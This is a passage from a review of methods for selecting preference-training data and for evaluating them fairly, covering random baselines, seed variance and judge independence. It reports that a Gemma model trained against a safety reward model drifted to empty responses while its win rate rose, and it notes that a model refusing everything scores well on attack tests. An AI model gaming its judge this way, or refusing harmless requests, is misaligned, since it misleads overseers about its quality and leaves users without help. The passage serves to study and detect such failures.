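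The win rate can rise even as a model becomes useless. In one run with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, the average response to 16 test prompts shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 updates and 4 after 300. By 500 updates every response was empty, and the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%. Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, may have scored empty responses higher because they can't be harmful. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa as the judge responded with a remark about an election.

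These experiments are narrower in scope than the title suggests. Oh and colleagues tested one active method, which selected from new, unlabelled pairs, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Pruning a fixed dataset can also remove wrong labels, which active selection can't do. The results still show that random selection is a strong baseline, and that a win rate from the training judge isn't enough to establish quality.

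### Comparisons at equal size

Tests that control for dataset size give mixed results. For *Atla Selene Mini*, Atla used a public reward model to filter four of its largest training datasets. For each dataset, it compared a filtered subset with a random subset of the same size, for example 20,000 examples each. Filtering was highly effective on some datasets and made less difference on others, so Atla set a separate threshold for each dataset and used these trials to decide which filtered sets to include. Selene Mini is trained to evaluate other models' answers, so the effects could differ for a model that answers users directly.

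Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, found a clearer advantage over random selection. They had a Mistral model write 54,236 responses and used three copies of a Qwen model to score each for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. They kept the 1,871 responses that were clearly good or bad on all three scores, then trained Mistral on them with KTO. This method uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. The trained model averaged 7.50 over four seeds on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded its answers in 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Training on 1,871 random responses gave 7.10.

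That gap is several times the variation between seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model scored 7.41 before any of this training, so most of the gap comes from training on random examples making the model worse. The filter also determines which responses are labeled good or bad, and the random examples probably had less reliable labels as well as less careful selection.

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) tests a method that turns 20 preference pairs into written instructions for a language model, without changing its weights. The researchers chose the pairs at random or by one of four rules based on quality scores, then compared the instructed model's answers with those of a DPO-trained model. Random selection did best when the instructions were a descriptive paragraph, with an average win rate of 69.8%, compared with 57.6% for the best of the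 four rules. When the instructions were a numbered list, random selection ranked near the bottom at 46.6%, while pairs with a small quality gap gave 58.4%.

A single draw of 20 pairs is weak evidence about random selection in general. On one dataset about factual honesty, randomly chosen pairs gave win rates of 93% with 20 pairs, 27% with 30 and 75% with 40. The number of pairs can hardly explain these changes, so much of the difference between selection rules may also depend on which 20 pairs were chosen.

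The choice of pairs can matter a great deal even when the dataset size is fixed. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO to propose engine designs that are feasible and close to a target mass. They ranked the same pool of candidate designs in several ways and built 4,000 preference pairs from each ranking. One ranking compared feasibility first and then mass, and the others summed feasibility and mass scores with different weights. Before training, 2.6% of the model's designs met both requirements.

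| How the candidates were ranked | Pairs in common with the feasibility-first set | Designs that met both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility first, then mass | 100% | 31.1% |
| Scores added with equal weight | 10% | 13.4% |
| Weight tuned to pick the best design | 21% | 25.8% |
| Weight chosen to contrast both qualities | 15% | 31.2% |

With equal weights, the feasibility score dominated, so the chosen and rejected designs differed much more in feasibility than in mass error, and the model learned little about mass. The best weight for building training pairs differed from the best weight for picking a finished design. The most successful weighted ranking shared only 15% of its pairs with the feasibility-first set but produced an equally good model, so two good subsets of a dataset can have little overlap.

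The rule behind that success didn't carry over to programs that process heart recordings. Cieślak and Łubiński applied a version of it to them in a preregistered test, and its results didn't match those of the feasibility-first ranking for any of the three model families. They were 34 points lower for Llama, 19 lower for Phi and 12 higher for Gemma. Much of the Llama gap came from two of the three runs collapsing. The experiments also didn't include a random subset, so they show that pair selection matters but not how often a scoring rule beats random selection.

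### Losses behind a higher average

Pruning can remove pairs a model needs even when its average benchmark score improves. Llama trained on the first filtered mixture from Djuhera and colleagues had a slightly higher average than Llama trained on TuluDPO, but it scored lower on nine of the 14 benchmarks. Gains of 4.7 points on TruthfulQA and 4.2 on a reasoning test outweighed the losses, which included coding, instruction-following, general knowledge and advanced mathematics.

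The model of Yao and colleagues had the highest overall MT-Bench score of those they compared, but its mathematics score fell from 6.45 before training to 5.70 after. They suggest that the conciseness score penalised long derivations and that the filter kept few mathematics examples. Ordinary DPO lowered the mathematics score even more, so filtering isn't the only possible cause. The size of the loss is also uncertain because MT-Bench has only about ten conversations per category.

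### What a fair test needs

A fair test requires training at least three models: one on the full dataset, one on the selected subset and one on a random subset of the same size. Suppose their win rates are 60%, 66% and 64%. The selected subset beats the full dataset by six points, but the random subset beats it by four, so only two points come from selecting examples by score. The researcher should also draw several random subsets, because a single draw may be unusually good or bad.

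Training on the full dataset and the pruned subset for the same number of steps shows whether the removed pairs did harm. A subset of 70,000 pairs needs about 1.43 passes to match the number of steps in one pass through 100,000. Repeating pairs can cause overfitting, so it helps to report results for both equal passes and equal steps. If the subset produces a better model only with equal passes, shorter training may be the reason.

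Filtering inside each batch also keeps the number of steps equal. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient of every pair in a batch and, before each update, drops the pairs whose gradients point against the batch average. This assumes that the average points in a useful direction, but one large gradient can make it point the wrong way. Suppose three good pairs each have a gradient of 1 and a harmful pair has a gradient of −4. The average is −0.25, so the rule drops the three good pairs and keeps the harmful one. A variant that compares each pair only with the others in the batch would drop all four.

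Tests with fewer seeds can detect only larger gains. In Oh and colleagues' harmlessness experiments, with a strong reward model as judge, win rates under random selection had a standard deviation of about three points between seeds. With that much variation, three seeds per method can detect only a gap of about five points or more, and detecting a two-point gap would take about 18 seeds per method. Two points was the small-margin rule's largest gain over random pairs on AlpacaEval 2. Researchers should also choose the removal rate on separate validation data, so that a rate that did well by chance doesn't inflate the final result.

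A model used to select the training data should not also judge the results. Yao and colleagues report one score based on the same Qwen models that filtered their examples, but they treat it only as a check that training worked. It would have been a misleading measure of quality. SimPO, a rival training method, scored 87.6%, close to their method's 90.7%, even though SimPO's MT-Bench score of 7.23 was lower than the untrained model's. For their main comparisons with rival methods, they used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges and reported wins minus losses.

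Capability tests should cover the skills that the filter might remove, and safety tests should check for excessive refusal, since a model that refuses everything resists every attack. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) measures general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusals of harmless requests alongside attacks. In its data-efficiency test with a small Qwen model, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time after DPO on 1,000 high-quality pairs and 25.0% after DPO on 5,000 pairs from the full data. Each figure comes from a single run, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the smaller set was better, but the similar results suggest that most of the larger set added little protection against those attacks.
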